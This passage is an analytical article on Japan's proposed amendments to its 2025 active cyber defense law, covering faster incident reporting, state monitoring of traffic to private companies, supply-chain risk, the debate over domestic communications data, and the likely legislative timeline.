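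Shortening the reporting deadlines is probably the easiest of the four changes. The 2025 law contains the duty to report, but a joint order of the ministries sets the deadlines, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). Ministers should therefore be able to change them without going to the Diet.

Takaichi asked Furukawa only to "aim" for the new times. She did not say whether he should set a deadline in hours in the order or persuade operators to report sooner under the present wording. Nihon Jiji Shimbun wants a deadline in hours, because operators can interpret "promptly" differently. It adds that the first report covers only what the operator knows by then, so a deadline of a few hours would not force anyone to finish an investigation.

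That is a good argument, as long as the first report is short. On the first day of an attack, a company's few specialists are trying to stop it and may not yet know whether they are looking at an intruder or a fault. They can send a two-line notice in minutes, but if the form has a page of technical questions, they will either neglect the repair or guess at the answers.

A same-day rule would also leave some delay in place, because the reporting period starts only when the operator becomes aware of the attack. In Miyake's example, where a cloud provider takes three days to tell its customer, the government would still lose those three days. Watanabe advises companies to write contracts that require contractors to notify them quickly.

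The rule would apply to only about 260 companies. Restaurant chains and online shops, for example, would still not have to report anything to the NCO.

### Suspicious traffic to private companies

The NCO monitors suspicious traffic to government bodies. It does not monitor private networks in the same way, and usually learns of an attack on a company from the company, a ministry, the police or a security firm. Takaichi asked Furukawa to draw on examples from major countries in studying a system that would let the NCO detect and analyze suspicious traffic to companies too.

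She left open whether companies would have to agree. In a voluntary system, a company might let the NCO put a sensor where its network meets the internet. This would need relatively little new law, but mostly companies that already take security seriously would sign up. Alternatively, telecom carriers could supply data about traffic reaching companies that had never asked for help. That would also reach careless companies, but it would need a legal basis and independent supervision, as the 2025 law provides for communications information.

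Furukawa would also have to choose which companies to cover. The NCO cannot study alerts from millions of businesses, so he might start with those that hold the most personal data, or with security and cloud companies that each protect many others.

Agreements under the 2025 law will let the government analyze only the traffic that a company receives from abroad. Takaichi referred to suspicious traffic to companies but did not say where it starts. If the new system covers attacks from hijacked machines in Japan, it will raise the same constitutional question as the LDP's request, even if ministers present it as a technical service.

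Takaichi did not name the countries she had in mind. The 2024 panel of experts had cited foreign laws that allow the state to use communications data for national security, but a country can have such a law without monitoring any retailer's network. To make a useful comparison, the government would have to name specific foreign programs and explain whether companies join them by choice.

### Supply-chain risk

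An attacker can reach a company through its suppliers, such as through a flaw in software it has bought or a contractor with access to its systems. The state has some powers to deal with this. A 2022 economic security law requires core operators to let the government screen certain important equipment before they install it. Article 42 of the 2025 cyber law also lets ministers make requests of suppliers about flaws in their products, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun points out that suppliers only have to make an effort to comply.

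Takaichi told ministers to keep checking the government's systems and to study what rules the public and private sectors need to reduce the risk. She did not say whether the rules would be binding, which products they would cover or who would pay to replace equipment.

She gave the leading role to the National Security Secretariat rather than the NCO, which suggests she is thinking partly of products from countries Japan does not trust. That danger differs from the one behind the autumn leaks. A ban on a foreign maker's routers would not have helped Daiichi Kosho, whose possible leak came through a contractor, or JR East, which linked its own possible leak to an attack on its cloud provider. Those companies needed suppliers with better security, and perhaps contracts that let them check it.

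The 2024 panel had already proposed a more modest rule for ordinary flaws. According to the summary of its report, it wanted the law to make software suppliers responsible for telling customers about vulnerabilities and when support for a product will end. A small shop cannot test the software it buys, but it can stop using a product if it knows the maker will soon stop fixing it.

### Amending the 2025 law

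Takaichi's order to consider amending the law came unusually early, about a year before the rules on communications information were due to take effect and four years before the law's planned review.

An amendment could help the government learn more without collecting more internet traffic. At his press conference on November 10, Furukawa said the government could also do this by bringing more companies into the public-private council, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. Members would share what they already see on their own systems and their customers', so the government would not have to copy anyone's communications. This would take time because companies have to agree to join, but the government would not need to make a constitutional argument for it.

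Many people in the ruling parties want more than this. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026), the government and the ruling bloc began serious discussions on November 9 about allowing monitoring of communications within Japan. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara said that day only that they would discuss how to strengthen information gathering.

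Furukawa was more cautious the next day. He said the government was only starting to consider how to conduct the debate. He gave three reasons for care. A larger council was an alternative, and covering traffic from abroad had already raised many difficult points. That part of the law was also not yet in force, so nobody knew what problems it would cause in practice. He would not say whether the government was leaning toward including domestic traffic.

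Akinai reports that the LDP, in its written request, asked the government to be willing to consider using domestic data if foreign-related data proved insufficient to prevent harm. The request was milder than some of the coverage suggests and did not include a general power to monitor people in Japan.

### The case for using domestic data

Ruling party members argue that the traffic the law covers does not provide enough information to prevent attacks. For example, if an attacker abroad reaches companies in Tokyo through a hijacked server in Osaka, analysts who see only the commands arriving in Osaka may not know whom to warn.

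The exclusion also gives attackers an advantage if they use a machine in Japan for the last step, as anyone who reads the law can see. Residential proxies make this easier, because an attacker can get a Japanese address by using an ordinary household's camera or router.

According to the police, 99.4 percent of attack-related packets came from foreign addresses, which counts against this argument. A draft of the 2024 panel's report also assumed that most of the hijacked machines were outside Japan. If so, adding domestic traffic might reveal little.

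But the figure counts packets, not successful break-ins. The police should be able to estimate how many of the autumn break-ins came through machines in Japan, because the joint investigation is collecting evidence from many of the victims. That estimate would be much better evidence for or against an amendment than another packet count.

### The objection from secrecy and privacy

Domestic traffic includes most of what people in Japan do online, such as messaging family, transferring money and making doctors' appointments. Attacks are a tiny part of this traffic, so to search for them the government would first have to copy a great deal of unrelated data, even if software deleted it immediately. Records of who contacted whom, and when, can reveal a lot even without the text of the messages.

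TV Asahi noted on October 1 that there was already concern that collecting the data covered by the present law might violate the secrecy of communications. The government answers that the restriction on that secrecy is necessary and limited. An amendment would have to pass the same test, and for now the government would find it hard to show that its existing powers are inadequate, because it has never used them. The LDP's request applies only if foreign-related data is insufficient, and no one can check that from experience before November 2027.

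However well the system works, it would miss attacks sent from Osaka to Tokyo, because the law does not cover domestic traffic. Supporters can argue that they don't need experience to find this gap. But the Diet cannot tell from this gap alone whether the missed attacks are common or serious enough to justify searching domestic traffic.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun says a lack of experience is no excuse for not deciding how to run the debate. It wants the government to publish a timetable and a draft of the procedures soon. The government could do both and still wait for some results before asking the Diet to vote.

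Critics also fear that the state will find other uses for the data. On July 28 another LDP body, the intelligence strategy headquarters, proposed a law on foreign intelligence gathering that would extend the interception of communications to national security purposes. In *安保口実通信傍受 新法提言* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, attacked this as warrantless interception that would open the way to arbitrary decisions and violate the secrecy of communications. The proposal is separate from the one on cyber defense, and the 2025 law does not let officials use communications information for ordinary criminal investigations. But a future Diet could change that limit, and the equipment for copying the traffic would already be in place.

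In *Japan's Cyber-Intelligence Overhaul is an Opportunity to Champion the Rule of Law*, Sugiyama (2026) presents the reforms as a chance for Japan to show its commitment to the rule of law at home and abroad, rather than treating security and rights as opposed, as some commentary does.

### Possible safeguards

Lawmakers could adapt the safeguards in the 2025 law, such as automatic filtering and approval by the oversight commission. Nihon Jiji Shimbun expects the debate to focus on how to redesign them for domestic traffic. The government had not published a design when Furukawa spoke.

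The Diet could change the rules only for companies that sign an agreement, letting the government search the domestic part of the traffic they hand over, which the software must now discard. This would help the company in Tokyo without any new tapping of telecom lines. The company's customers would not have consented themselves, though, so lawmakers might require the commission to approve these agreements rather than just be notified of them.

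Collecting domestic data without an agreement would be a much bigger step. The Diet could limit collection to traffic involving a particular server that the government already has good reason to suspect, as the law does for traffic into and out of Japan. It could also rule out the broader searches that the law allows for foreign traffic passing through the country. Under these limits, analysts could follow an attack from a known server in Osaka, but could not search domestic traffic for unknown servers.

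If the commission's annual outline gave separate figures for domestic data, it would help the Diet judge whether officials were using the power as rarely as they had promised.

### A hypothetical retailer

The following company and attack are hypothetical. A clothing chain in Tokyo runs an online shop and is not a core infrastructure operator. On Saturday night an attacker abroad uses a hijacked server in Osaka to enter the shop's systems and copy a million customers' records. The chain's staff discover the breach on Wednesday.

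Under present law, the chain must report the leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's guidelines allow roughly three to five days for a first report, so it is due by about Monday. A full report is due within 60 days of the discovery, because an intruder caused the leak. The chain must also tell its customers, but it has no legal duty to inform the police, METI or the NCO.

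METI may still hear about it, because Takaichi's October 26 order to collect information for the NCO covers victims in every industry. The ministry can telephone the chain, which can either help or say that its lawyers have advised it to wait.

The NCO receives very little information directly. Government slides from December 2025 list five ways in which information reaches the state under the law: agreements on traffic data, collection without an agreement, equipment registration, incident reports and the council. Registration and incident reports do not apply to the chain, and neither way of collecting traffic data is in force. The council is the only remaining route, and only if the chain is a member. Otherwise the NCO depends on METI, the police or the news, and might hear on Wednesday or several weeks later.

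| Change | Who must be told about the theft | What the NCO could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing communications rules, once in force | No one new | Possibly the attacker's commands to Osaka, but not the theft |
| More companies in the council | The council, if the chain is a member and the government asks | What the chain or its security company shares |
| Same-day reports from core operators | No one new | Nothing about the chain, but news of attacks on core operators sooner |
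| NCO monitoring of traffic to companies | Undecided | Possibly the connection on Saturday night, if the system covers the chain and domestic traffic |
| Supply-chain rules | Undecided | Perhaps that the chain's software has a serious flaw |
| Use of domestic communications data | No one new | Possibly the connection from Osaka, and other companies the server contacted |

Same-day reporting could help the chain indirectly. Suppose the same attacker had entered a railway's systems through the Osaka server, and the railway had discovered the intrusion on Thursday, two days before the theft. If the railway had reported it that day, the NCO could have published the server's address on Friday. If the railway had taken five days to report it, the warning would have come after the chain had lost its data.

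NCO monitoring could give the earliest warning, but only if someone recognized the attack. Online shops normally encrypt their traffic, so a sensor outside the chain's systems might show that a server in Osaka had received an unusually large amount of data, but not what the data was. A legitimate backup can look much the same. If the NCO's staff did not already know about the server, they might not examine the transfer closely on a Saturday night.

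Domestic communications data would probably help the attacker's next victims more than it would help this one. Once analysts knew about the Osaka server, they could find other companies it had contacted and warn them. But the law would have to let them act within hours, and a request to the oversight commission might take longer.

None of the changes would clearly require the chain to tell the NCO on Wednesday. The simplest remedy might be for the privacy commission to pass the technical parts of the reports it already receives to the NCO, or for the law to require companies that hold a lot of personal data to send the same notice to both bodies. Takaichi's four orders included neither. The LDP wanted the commission to act more firmly against companies that report late, which would at least encourage the chain to report promptly to the commission.

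A clothing chain would also have to do much of the practical work itself, which would be much harder without internet and security businesses like GMO's. After the attackers published data said to belong to GMO's customers, GMO worked with other companies, and the attackers' site lost its domain early on October 28. That day GMO offered rewards of up to $1 million in total for information about the culprits and received 113 tips in six hours, according to Akinai.

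### What the parties want

The Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, held an emergency meeting on October 28 to hear from ministries and review a draft proposal to the government. Its policy chief, Eri Tokunaga, said the leaks could affect people's lives and that the effectiveness of the government's cybersecurity measures was in question. The party's announcement that day did not include the draft's contents, so it does not show the party's view on domestic data.

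Its lawmakers had been more specific in an upper house committee the day before. Kenji Katsube asked the government to stop leaving systems with known flaws in use, citing old websites built with PHP. Yuko Mori asked who would guarantee people's savings if an attack undermined the payment system, and suggested keeping some non-digital alternatives. Their points were more about basic security and responsibility for losses than surveillance powers.

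The Democratic Party for the People, another opposition party, is closer to the LDP on changing the law. Its leader, Yuichiro Tamaki, said on October 27 that the new system might already be obsolete, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). He argued that attackers gain an advantage over defenders because they use AI without restrictions, and said he would propose an "Active Cyber Defense 2.0". The government could therefore get some opposition votes for an amendment, though not necessarily for one on domestic traffic.

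Tamaki spoke 26 days after the main powers took effect and before the communications rules had started. Much of the system had never operated, so it is hard to call it obsolete. His case is stronger if he means that the system was not designed for attacks on hundreds of ordinary companies.

The LDP's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin), set out its security policy in June, before the attacks, in *「危機の 30 年」時代の国家安全保障戦略* (2026). The paper calls for a much stronger intelligence system and for stronger capabilities in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which it treats as part of defense policy. Ishin is therefore likely to be sympathetic to better information gathering, but we can't infer from its general support for stronger intelligence which safeguards it would accept for domestic communications.

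No major business federation or lawyers' association appears to have published a position on the autumn proposals by early December. But some business groups already have influence over how the government applies the 2025 law. According to Cabinet Office minutes from September 2025, an expert panel on the law's enforcement included senior people from the business federation Keidanren, the executives' association Keizai Doyukai, the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and NTT, as well as a practicing lawyer and several law professors.

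Telecom companies would have to help copy domestic traffic and answer to angry customers. Large manufacturers might welcome better warnings about attacks on their suppliers but dislike binding rules on what they can buy. Small businesses would worry mostly about cost.

### When the Diet might act

The next opportunity for a bill is the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which should open in January and run for 150 days. On November 10, a reporter asked Furukawa whether the government aimed to submit a bill in that session and whether it would first set up an expert panel. He gave no specific answer to either question. The government does not appear to have announced a panel or a bill by early December.

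The timeline of the 2025 law suggests that a bill on domestic traffic would be difficult to finish in that session. The expert panel for that law took about six months, and the Diet's final vote came almost six months later. If a new panel started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would report in the summer, around the end of the session. The government could save time by giving the question to the existing panel on enforcement or by not consulting a panel, but it would have less support from independent experts on the most sensitive constitutional point.

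A smaller bill, such as one that brought more companies into the council or strengthened suppliers' duties, could be ready sooner. If the government waited until the ordinary session of 2028 to address domestic traffic, lawmakers would have at least a few weeks' experience of the rules on foreign-related data before they voted.

Ministers are also reviewing Japan's AI law. Furukawa said that a working group began examining how Japan regulates AI at the end of October. On November 9, Takaichi told an international meeting on AI security that her government would review the AI law and related rules. Furukawa linked this work to better risk assessment and information sharing with other countries.
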